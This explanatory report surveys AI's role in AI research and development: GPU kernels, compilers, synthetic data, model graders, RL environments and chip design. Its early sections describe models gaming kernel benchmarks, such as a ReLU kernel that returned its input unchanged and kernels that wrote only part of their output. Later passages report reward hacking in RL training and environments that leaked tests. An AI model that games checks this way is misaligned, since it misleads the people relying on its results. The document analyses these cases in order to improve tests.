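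Checks that allow for rounding errors can also let wrong answers through. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) report an example in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* involving softmax, which turns each row of numbers into shares that add up to 1. KernelBench's softmax problem has rows of 393,216 numbers, so a typical correct share is about 0.0000025. At the precision they used, the benchmark accepted any error below 0.01, so an output of all zeros would have passed. One kernel appeared to be 283 times faster but had written only 0.3% of its output. Another, which they considered their best result for two days, split each row into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each, so the row added up to 384 instead of 1.

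Zhang and colleagues found a different trick with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. All the test inputs were positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged. The kernel passed the test with a reported speed-up of 374 times.

A better test compares the error with the size of the correct answer, confirms that the kernel has filled in its whole output, and checks known properties, such as that softmax rows add up to 1. It also uses inputs that the model hasn't prepared for. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the negative numbers immediately exposed the ReLU kernel. People can catch some false results by asking whether they are physically possible. Agarwal and colleagues knew that no kernel could make softmax 283 times faster, because softmax spends most of its time moving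 data to and from memory.

A kernel's measured speed-up also depends on how PyTorch, the baseline, is set up. Nvidia's recent chips have a mode that multiplies matrices much faster with slightly less precision, and PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code. KernelBench's usual comparison leaves it off, so a model's kernel can beat PyTorch just by using it. For GPT-5.5 on chains of operations, turning the mode on for PyTorch as well cut the average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the extra correctness tests lowered it only to 0.85. The slow baseline therefore inflated the score far more than cheating did. On single operations, the extra tests mattered more, lowering the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17 with PyTorch's fast mode still off.

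A careful tester also times both programs in the same session, discards the first runs while the chip warms up, and averages many later ones. Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 trials per kernel and compared each kernel with the fastest of several PyTorch versions. They still made ten measurement errors in 19 experiments, and two of these hid real gains. In one case, their timing loop let the chip slow down between trials, so they withdrew a genuine result. They found four of the ten errors by running a kernel they already knew to be good through the whole test.

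These flaws matter more if a company uses the scores for reinforcement learning, because the training also rewards cheating. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained this way to write kernels, and reports that cheating was common. Sometimes the model copied the PyTorch version it was supposed to replace, so the researchers added strict rules to reject such answers.

### How much of the running time new kernels can reach

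After these checks, Agarwal and colleagues confirmed speed-ups from GPT-5.6 on 22 of 56 single operations, with a median of 1.235 times. The reasons were often easy to see. For example, when two matrices contain only zeros below the diagonal, so does their product. GPT-5.6's kernel skipped that half of the product, while PyTorch computed it.

Agarwal and colleagues then measured the share of a model's running time that such kernels could affect, which limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). In a language model with 70 billion parameters, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the others) took 86% of the time. Those operations already run on kernels that experts have tuned for years. Only 9% of the time went on operations that the researchers thought a new kernel could improve. For a language model with about 15 billion parameters, that share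 was 17% when answering users and 16% in training.

Updating the parameters took another 18% of the smaller model's training time, and no kernel can speed this up much. Each update has to move 6 bytes for each of 14.7 billion parameters, or 88 gigabytes. At about 1.5 terabytes per second, that takes 59 milliseconds, and the existing code already took only 56.

If 22 in 56 new kernels are faster, with a median speedup of 1.235 times, Amdahl's law gives a total saving of about 0.7% to 1.3% for these language models. Agarwal and colleagues also give a higher range of 1.3% to 2.5%, but it is based on GPT-5.6's success rate on recommendation systems, which was higher. One of its kernels for recommendation systems looked up eight tables at once instead of one after another and ran almost 7 times faster. The estimated saving for these systems was 8.6%.

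AlphaEvolve's result suggests that this ceiling is too low for a long search. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by improving a matrix multiplication kernel, the kind of operation that Agarwal and colleagues counted as out of reach. Their estimate fits a model that writes a kernel in a few attempts. If a longer search could make all of the matrix multiplication and attention in the 70-billion-parameter model 23% faster, the total saving would be about 16%, but neither study shows a total saving close to that.

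### A C compiler written by agents

Kernels reach the chip through a compiler. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether agents could write a compiler without supervision. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the C programming language that could compile the Linux operating system.

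Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared copy. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, so that no other agent would take it, and started a new session when it finished. No agent was in charge of the others. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because an agent with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem.

This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could fix a different one. But compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of Linux, while the new compiler handled only a random selection of files. If the result failed to run, the new compiler had probably miscompiled one of those files, and different agents could look for different bugs.

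After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000, not counting Carlini's time. It could build a working version of Linux for three chip families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. In a review quoted by Willison, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, called the code a "competent textbook implementation".

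The compiler still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC chips, because its own code for that stage took up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were unreliable. The compiler failed on some projects, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

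### Compilers for machine learning

A machine-learning compiler takes a description of a model and produces fast kernels for a particular chip. Its purpose is speed, which was the C compiler's weakest point. Carlini's agents also had decades' worth of tests and a trusted compiler to compare against, while engineers building a compiler for a new AI chip may have neither. His experiment is good evidence that agents can build a large, mostly correct program, but weak evidence that they can improve the compilers used to train AI.

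AlphaEvolve provides more direct evidence. Google's machine-learning compiler, XLA, translates a model through several intermediate versions before it reaches the chip. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit one of these versions for a heavily used model that ran on GPUs. AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel 32% faster and the surrounding code 15% faster, although XLA had already optimised both. The evaluator compared every change with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every input.

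This saved time in running a finished model, not in training one. AlphaEvolve also improved XLA's output for a single model but did not change XLA itself, so other models did not benefit. Novikov and colleagues suggest adding such improvements to the compiler, which would benefit every model that uses it. Google DeepMind reported in a 2026 update that AlphaEvolve had since contributed compiler optimisation ideas that reduced the storage space software needs by nearly 9%, but did not say whether this involved a machine-learning compiler.

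Better compilers can also help AI write kernels. The compiler for Triton, a language for writing kernels, handles many of the low-level details. Agarwal and colleagues gave a small open model from Alibaba the same problems in CUDA and in Triton. It solved 10.7% of them in Triton and none in CUDA, mostly because its CUDA code would not compile.

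## Training data, feedback and tests produced by models

Models now supply some of the data that models learn from and some of the scores their answers receive in training. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) names two papers from 2022 as early cases of AI contributing directly to AI research. In one, Zelikman and colleagues had a model write solutions to problems and then trained it on the successful ones, a method they called STaR. In the other, *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare answers, which human raters had done before.

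### Filtering and rewriting web text

The data pipeline starts with crawled web pages. Grading every page with a large model would cost too much, so developers commonly use one to grade a sample, then train a small classifier to imitate those grades and score the rest. The output is still text that people wrote, with the low-scoring pages removed.

People decide what counts as a good page. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the company brought in more subject experts to define quality in detail. It also removed poor machine translations and text written by weaker models, which mostly repeat what the data already contains and may do harm over a long training run.

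Other developers have models rewrite good web pages, which produces synthetic data (training data written by a model). *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the largest documented efforts, in which the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's model. About 6.5 trillion came from rewriting web pages, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a lesson.

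Rewriting adds few new facts, so a fair test has to use the same source text for each model. *BeyondWeb* (2025), whose method DatologyAI built on, trained one small model on 10 billion tokens of good web text twice, and another on the same text once plus a rewritten version. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the share of synthetic text from 10% to 90%. Every mixture beat the baseline score of 13.8, and the best score, 16.8, came with 60% to 80% synthetic text. The models still needed original web text for common sense and variety of language.

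The same study found that, for most prompts, rewriters with more than a billion parameters gave almost no further gain. If a small model rewrites a page about as well as a large one, a better model won't produce much better training text for its successor.

Models also write questions and answers for training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from Nvidia, describes a set modelled on the training questions of public tests. Adding this set to a training run of 100 billion tokens raised a model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Its average score in mathematics rose only from 87.6 to 87.9. Nvidia kept the tests' held-out questions away from the generator, but some of the GPQA gain may come from practice with the format.

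Developers rarely say how much of the final training mixture a model wrote. Microsoft used no model-written text in pre-training, as described earlier. Nvidia reports filtered and synthetic web text together, as 49% of the first phase of pre-training and 38% of the second. DatologyAI's 8 trillion tokens would be about 40% of the 20-trillion-token mixture for Trinity Large if all were used, but Arcee does not state a share. DeepSeek does not state one either, nor does the phone maker Xiaomi in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). All of these companies release their models openly, and most of the leading closed developers publish less.

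### Keeping only the correct answers

A model can learn from answers it can already produce if something other than the model picks out the good ones. In STaR, the researchers asked a model to reason through questions with known answers and kept the reasoning that reached the correct answer. Where the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained the model on the reasoning they had kept and repeated the process.

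Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 20% of the time and makes eight attempts at each problem. If the attempts are independent, all eight fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so at least one is right about 83% of the time. On 1,000 problems, the model produces 8,000 answers, of which about 1,600 are correct. A reliable checker keeps only those, so every answer in the new training set is correct even though most of the model's answers were wrong.

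Real attempts are not independent. If the model always solves one problem in five and never solves the others, its average is still 20%, but eight attempts solve no more problems than one does. The method therefore helps most on problems the model sometimes gets right. In Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, for example, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks per training step. Xiaomi dropped the tasks where all the attempts passed or all failed, because those results don't show which attempts were better.

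A weak checker undoes much of the benefit. If it accepted every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, it would keep 1,600 right answers and 640 wrong ones in the example above, so 29% of the new training data would be wrong. The damage would be far greater on harder problems, where new training data would be most valuable. If the model succeeded only 2% of the time, the same checker would keep 160 right answers and 784 wrong ones, so 83% of the data would be wrong.

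*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured this kind of error in published data behind an open coding agent. Each solution had passed its task's tests. Rajan ran 873 solutions that differed from the reference fix and found that 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case covered by the task description. Many of those differences were harmless. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and a second reviewer's verdicts put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled the cases, so this range depends on models' judgement.

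It isn't clear how much such errors hurt the trained model. Rajan makes no claim about this and cites an experiment on simple programming problems in which leaky tests changed the final score by only 0.20 points.

### Learning from another model

Developers can also train one model on another's output, which they call distillation. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek described training six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's checked solutions to reasoning problems. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a competition mathematics test. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0% on the same test.

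In this case the student copied finished text. In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and at each step the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets guidance on its own mistakes, and on every token rather than once per answer.

DeepSeek now uses this method to combine specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company trained separate models for different subjects with reinforcement learning, then distilled them into one model instead of running its usual mixed stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used more than 40 teachers for V4.1-Flash. A student that only imitates is unlikely to outperform a teacher in that teacher's subject, but it can become better overall than any single specialist.

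The data can also pass on traits unintentionally. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue number sequences. The sequences never mentioned cats, but after training on them a student model sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and showed it in a small Qwen model. They did not find it when teacher and student started from different base models.

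The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern for companies that train all of a model's parameters. But the original result shows that developers can't always tell what a student will pick up by reading the training data, so they also have to test the student.

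### Models as graders

Developers used to rely on people to rate qualities that no program can check, such as tone. *Constitutional AI* replaced some of those ratings in two stages. First, a model answered provocative requests, then criticised and revised its answers using a written principle. The researchers trained a model on the revisions. In the second stage, a model chose which of two answers better followed a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, whose scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles and still rated which answers were helpful.

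Model graders are now a routine expense. Nvidia trained one to score answers for Nemotron 3 Ultra and released it along with the model. Xiaomi's grader compares several solutions to the same coding task, because tests can't separate a clean solution from a clumsy one that also passes. Xiaomi put the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo model at $2.6 million. Grading accounted for 12.7% of that, or about $330,000.

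*Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises research showing that these graders' verdicts can depend on the order and length of the answers, and that graders tend to favour answers from their own model family. A developer can cancel the effect of order by running each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Choosing a grader from another family only partly removes the family bias, because graders also favour models that behave like them.

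A model's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because a good model's answer may deserve to rank first. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with a more trusted judgement of the same answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which counts a judge as biased only if it favours its own bad answers more often than equally bad ones from a similar model. This allows for the mistakes any judge makes on hard questions.

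In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Each model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Terra, a GPT model, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors' answers. The panel ranked Terra second overall, so its high ranking of itself was partly justified, but Terra and the other GPT model also showed the largest bias relative to the panel's rankings. The panel is an imperfect reference because its members can make the same mistake.

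A bias of this size may hardly matter when a company compares two very different models. As with flawed kernel tests, it matters more in reinforcement learning, where a grader that slightly prefers long answers can produce a model that gives long answers to every question. Self-preference is also a reason to be cautious when a company uses its own model to assess its progress, as Anthropic does when it has Claude rate how much of the company's development work Claude leads.

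### Tasks and environments for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning environment consists of a task, a place to carry it out (such as a set of files or a mock application), and a checker. Engineers can take days to build a good one by hand, so developers have started using agents to build them.

DeepSeek's pipeline for creating coding tasks starts with public software projects and difficult sessions that employees and outside partners recorded while using its agents. One agent decides whether a project can run in isolation and whether a program could verify the work. It then designs a task and lists what to test. A second agent installs the software, writes the tests and removes traces of the solution. Several other agents attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts to find errors and loopholes in the task. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it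 through the checks again.

DeepSeek also trains the model to build tasks, rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and free of serious flaws. This is closer to self-bootstrapping than rewriting web pages is, because a successor trained on better tasks may also become better at building them.

The company credits its synthetic data and environments with "essentially all" of the gains from this phase of V4.1-Flash's training, because it left the training algorithms unchanged. This is strong evidence that the data and environments matter, though it comes from the developer. The gains also depended on human work, since people supplied the software projects, recorded sessions and failure reports, and engineers designed the pipeline.

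Some pipelines need much less human input. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes one that turned 100 scenario names into 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. More than 85% of the generation steps succeeded on the first attempt. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 coding environments in nine programming languages, built by a pipeline from real bug reports and fixes. DeepSeek gives no count, and a count would be of little use without knowing the quality of the tasks.

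Automatic checks remove the worst tasks. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), every task must meet three conditions: a reference solution must run, the checker must accept the result, and the checker must reject the environment as it was before any work. The last condition rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. The pipeline then has a model attempt each task several times and discards any that the model never solves.

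Many faults still appear only during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers inspected their environments beforehand but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during one training run. One public environment revealed the names of its hidden tests. Another left the original fix in the project's history, a loophole that Microsoft's engineers also had to close.

Models are unreliable at repairing such faults. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block wrong solutions, and 61.9% of these tests also rejected the correct solution. Running each new test on the correct solution catches this mistake, but only if that solution is already known.

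Synthetic tasks also tend to be too easy. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) notes that the tasks developers use to evaluate agents are often much more complex than the synthetic tasks used to train them. Producing more tasks of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Fara-1.5* (2026) argues that variety matters more than volume. For that project, people and an agent worked together on only six detailed environments, including email, a calendar and an online marketplace.

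Some developers now generate tests the same way they generate training tasks. For *MintAct* (2026), a coding agent built training environments for a model that operates phones and computers, and the same pipeline produced test sets of 160 mobile and 140 desktop tasks. A high score on these tests shows that the model can handle this kind of artificial application, but real applications may differ in ways that neither the training tasks nor the test tasks include.

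### Repeated training on model output

If each model learns from the previous one's output, errors could build up. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text from its predecessor, and found that the text became steadily worse, which they called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If each phrase a model writes has a one in 10,000 chance of being a particular phrase, there is a 37% chance that the phrase never appears in 10,000 phrases. If it doesn't appear, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it.

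The main reply to concerns about model collapse is that developers keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that keeping the real data and adding each model generation's output to it prevents collapse rather than just delaying it.

A simple case shows why. Take a "model" that only estimates an average from n real measurements, and let V be the variance of its error. It generates n new measurements around its estimate, and the next model estimates the average again. If each model uses only the newest measurements, every round adds another V, so the variance after G rounds is

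G × V

If the measurements accumulate, the new ones make up only 1/k of the data in round k. Their error counts for 1/k as much, which adds V/k² to the variance. After G rounds it is

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²)

This never exceeds π²/6 times V, or about 1.64V. After ten rounds, the variance is 10V in the first case and 1.55V in the second. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit.

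Language models are far more complicated. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data protects well-behaved models, but that others can still collapse severely. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

That result and the finding that mixtures of 60% to 80% synthetic text work best can both be true, because they concern different questions. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a model keeps improving as its data grows without limit. The mixture experiments used small models and a fixed amount of data, and their synthetic text came from rewriting human-written pages once. Those experiments are good evidence about current practice, but they don't show what ten generations of rewriting would do.

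These theories also leave out the step of checking a model's output before training on it. In STaR, the known answers add information that the model didn't have, so the kept solutions are better than a random sample of its output. But checking preserves only the qualities it tests for. If a model solves every algebra problem the same way, a check of the answers passes all its correct solutions, and the next model is trained on no other method.

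## Chip design and data centres

Like a faster kernel, a faster chip lets an AI developer do more training or serve more users with the same electricity. But engineers can use a new kernel the day it passes its tests, while a new chip takes years to reach a data centre.

### How a chip gets made

Architects first decide what the chip should be good at, how much memory it needs and how its parts exchange data. Engineers then write the design in a hardware description language such as Verilog. This code, known as RTL, describes how data moves through the circuits at each tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers check that the code does what the architects intended, because a mistake in a finished chip can mean making it again.

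Synthesis software turns the RTL into logic gates, placement software positions the components on the chip, and routing software draws the wires between them. The company then sends the layout to a manufacturer such as TSMC, a step called tape-out. Once the factory has made the chips, technicians mount them in servers and connect the servers to power, cooling and a network.

The main suppliers of chip design software are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, these companies added machine learning to their tools in the early 2020s, mostly to search for better ways to implement a design that engineers had already specified. Newer tools use language models to write code, and agents to run several programs in a row and act on the results, but people still define the architecture.

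| Stage | Conventional software | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Simulators that estimate speed and power | Agents explore options, mostly in experiments |
| Hardware code | Editors and code checkers | Language models write and edit RTL |
| Verification | Simulators and proof tools | Language models write tests and trace failures |
| Synthesis | Programs that turn RTL into gates | Machine learning picks settings |
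| Placement and routing | Solvers that shorten wires and avoid crowding | Reinforcement learning places blocks; machine learning picks settings |
| Fabrication | Factory control systems | AI design tools do not shorten this stage |
| Installation and operation | Job schedulers and monitoring | Models help with cooling, scheduling and faults |

AI can also improve conventional chip design software. In *VPR-Evolve* (2026), agents rewrote a placement and routing program for FPGAs, which are chips that users can rewire after manufacture. The new version produced faster circuits. Changes to the code accounted for 62% of the gain, and tuning the rewritten program's settings for the rest.

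### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google's AlphaChip handles one part of chip placement, which is positioning the macros. Macros are large ready-made blocks, often memory, that share the chip with tens of thousands to millions of tiny gates. Where the macros go affects how long the wires are, and therefore how fast the chip runs and how much power it uses.

AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and groups the small gates into clusters. An agent trained by reinforcement learning then puts the macros on the grid one at a time. When it has placed the last one, a conventional program positions the clusters around them and scores the whole layout. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a study they have since revised, give the reward as

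reward = −(wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion)

Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are. On a test block that Google released, AlphaChip's layout had a wirelength of 0.092, a density of 0.509 and a congestion of 0.829 (all on scaled units), for a reward of −0.761. Shorter wires, lower density or less congestion would bring the reward closer to zero. The weights on these measures are adjustable. In Google's first version, described in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the reward covered only wirelength and congestion, and a rule kept the agent from placing parts in squares that were already too full.

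The reward is a stand-in for what engineers want, which is a fast, small chip that uses little power. Measuring those qualities means running commercial design software on every layout, which is too slow for an agent that needs many attempts to learn, partly because it gets no reward until a layout is complete. Google first trains the agent on other blocks, 20 of them for the published results, so that it doesn't start each new block from nothing.

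In 2021 Google researchers claimed in *Nature* that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as human experts' on all key measures. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists the chips that Google has since made with it. AlphaChip supplied 10 layouts for the TPU v5e, 15 for the v5p, 25 for Trillium and seven for Axion, a data-centre processor. No other AI design method covered here has as long a record in manufactured AI hardware. The counts don't show how much faster or cheaper AlphaChip made the chips.

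### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics doubt that reinforcement learning adds anything to older methods. They mainly compare it with simulated annealing, which engineers have used for decades. An annealing program starts from a layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement and, early on, some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre one. In 2022 a group at Google that included the chip researcher Igor Markov argued that a well-made annealing program beat AlphaChip. Cheng and his colleagues, who are mostly academics in San Diego, published a reimplementation in 2023 and also found AlphaChip lacking. Markov then drew on both studies in a critical review.

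Goldie and her co-authors, who created AlphaChip, replied that the 2023 study had not run their method properly. It had skipped pre-training on other chip blocks, which they regard as AlphaChip's main advantage. On one public processor design, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six. The study had also collected experience with 26 programs instead of the 512 Google used, and had stopped some training runs too early. It had tested AlphaChip on 45- and 12-nanometre designs, although Google developed it for manufacturing processes of 7 nanometres and below. They also report that a Google committee declined to publish the 2022 paper because its experiments did not support its conclusions.

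Markov had also alleged cherry-picking and misreporting, which Goldie and colleagues deny. *Nature* investigated the paper, carried out a second peer review and published an addendum in September 2024, but did not retract it. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that critics accused Google of overstating the benefits again when it publicised AlphaChip that same month.

The revised study by Cheng and colleagues, which runs to November 2025, answers most of the technical objections. It starts from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, uses 256 programs to collect experience, trains for twice as long as suggested and adds 7-nanometre designs. Of nine test cases, annealing scored better overall than AlphaChip in six and produced shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had better timing, measured by how far signals miss their deadlines, in six. On the larger designs,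 human experts beat AlphaChip on the main measures in five of six cases.

The older methods used far less computing time than AlphaChip. For one large design, AlphaChip used 21,507 processor-hours, counting each GPU as ten ordinary processors, while annealing used 896 and Cadence's commercial placement tool used fewer than three. Cadence's tool also produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases.

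Pre-training did not noticeably shorten AlphaChip's training on three versions of a small processor, although Google had found that it did. On the largest version of Google's test block, however, AlphaChip failed to learn at all when trained from scratch but succeeded after pre-training, which supports part of Goldie's argument.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a better reward score means a better chip, by ranking 30 good AlphaChip layouts for one design by score and by final quality. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.40 for the length of the finished wires but only 0.05 to 0.09 for timing. So once the agent has a reasonably good layout, improving its score further does little for the speed of the chip. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement? (2026)* argues that good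 placement depends on things the score leaves out, such as power delivery, and suggests learning the reward from human experts' layouts instead.

Google has not released the TPU blocks AlphaChip was built for, so nobody outside the company can verify how well it performs on them. Goldie and colleagues cite a blind comparison inside Google in May 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. They say licence terms prevent public comparisons with these tools. A second team at Google reproduced the *Nature* results, but as of November 2025 the code and data were not fully public.

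Both sides also have interests at stake. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up that aims to remove the chip design bottleneck, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. Markov worked at Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and Kahng helped create RePlAce, the academic program that AlphaChip's developers claimed to beat.

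The critics have the better evidence on the public designs. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip shows that its layouts are good enough for manufactured chips, but not that they make better chips than conventional software could. AlphaChip is also a weak example of self-bootstrapping, because it is a specialised network that learns from chip layouts, and a more capable Gemini does not improve it.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

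AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, has edited hardware code directly. Novikov and colleagues gave it the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which engineers had already optimised heavily, and asked for a version that used less area and power. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. For example, if a value in a circuit never exceeds 15, four bits are enough to hold it, and wires and gates for more bits are wasted.

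The rewritten circuit had to pass checks that it still computed the same results, and TPU designers then confirmed it was correct. Google put the change into the design of an upcoming TPU. The synthesis software independently made the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip probably gained little. The change did give Google's engineers cleaner source code and an earlier view of the circuit's real size.

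### Language models that write and verify hardware code

Hardware code is harder for language models than ordinary software. Public examples are scarcer because chip companies keep their designs private. Verilog code also describes circuits that all operate at once, rather than instructions that run in order.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists several benchmarks that go beyond writing small circuits. FIXME covers verification, HWE-Bench tests whether agents can repair real bugs from hardware projects, and CVDP covers both design and verification. When Pinckney and colleagues released CVDP in June 2025, the best models solved no more than 34% of its code-writing problems on the first attempt. Models released in 2026 are much better at programming in general, so this result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

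Improving a good processor is harder than writing a correct circuit. In one project, a language model designed new logic for a processor. The search took 18 days to gain another 0.9% on a set of single-core tests that researchers have worked on for years. Karandikar, a computer architecture researcher at Berkeley, told Tom's Hardware that the project was a "first sign of life" for models that invent logic instead of adjusting existing settings. People still supplied the main ideas, and the model worked out the details.

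Nvidia has an advantage over software vendors because it can train specialised models on its own RTL, documentation and engineering records. It uses these models for work that its hardware engineers used to do, though Nvidia distinguishes this from autonomous chip design, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's chips do most of the world's AI computing, so even a modest saving in design time could matter a great deal, but there is no public figure for the time saved.

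The design software companies now sell agents too. In September 2026, Synopsys announced a platform with seven specialised agents, which it planned to make generally available by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Cadence and Siemens have also announced agents for design and verification. These announcements show where the vendors are focusing, but independent measurements of the products will have to come from customers.

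### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

The best-documented case of language models helping to design a real AI chip is Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom. When OpenAI unveiled it in June 2026, engineering samples were already running models in the company's laboratory. The chip is for inference, which means running finished models, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that it isn't designed for training. It could still help AI development, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to run models that generate attempts.

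At first, OpenAI (2026) said only that its models had sped up parts of the Jalapeño chip's design and optimisation. In August, it reported in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI had tried out different implementations, shortened the rounds of design, measurement and verification, and optimised the arithmetic circuits. At the Hot Chips conference, OpenAI said that, compared with human-designed baselines, the AI-assisted circuits improved one type of multiplier by 56% and an accumulator, which adds up results, by 10%. The matrix units were also 10% smaller.

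The 56% could refer to speed, power, area or some combination. Smaller matrix units leave space for more computing, but the effect on the whole chip depends on how much of it they fill. If they took up 30% of the chip, shrinking them by 10% would free 3% of it. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) note in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI did not fully specify the conditions for these comparisons either.

OpenAI's most quoted claim is that its Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) shows that the nine months began with the first RTL, and that the architecture dates from late 2024. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the hiring of the team in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025. Shilov's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026) puts the usual design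 time for such a chip at 18 to 24 months. Nine months looks 2 to 2.7 times as fast as that, and 16 months looks 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast.

AI doesn't account for all of this. Broadcom could reuse circuits from its earlier chips, and Shan and colleagues also credit OpenAI's spending, its practical design choices and a very strong team. They still regard the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design. That seems likely, but nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

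AI has also helped OpenAI program the chip. For some parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those human experts wrote. The chip was new, so the experts had had little time to tune their kernels, whereas Nvidia's kernels have been tuned for years.

### Whole processors designed by agents

Several start-ups have gone further and asked agents to design a complete processor. None of the designs below has gone through a chip factory.

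Verkor's agent took 12 hours to turn a 219-word specification into a layout for VerCore, a small general-purpose processor. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* compares VerCore's speed to that of a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Verkor tested VerCore only in simulation, and the layout relies on an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory uses. Elektroniktidningen's *En AI har designat en Riscfemma* adds that the agent sometimes treated Verilog as sequential code, and that it optimised only when told to. Engineers would have to do more work before anyone could manufacture the chip.

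Architect Labs' Redwood is closer to AI hardware, since it runs language models with over a billion parameters. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company says its AI then wrote and verified the RTL and produced the firmware, all in under two weeks. Redwood runs on an FPGA, so other people can watch it work. But the company's claim of 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer is a projection for a chip that hasn't been built.

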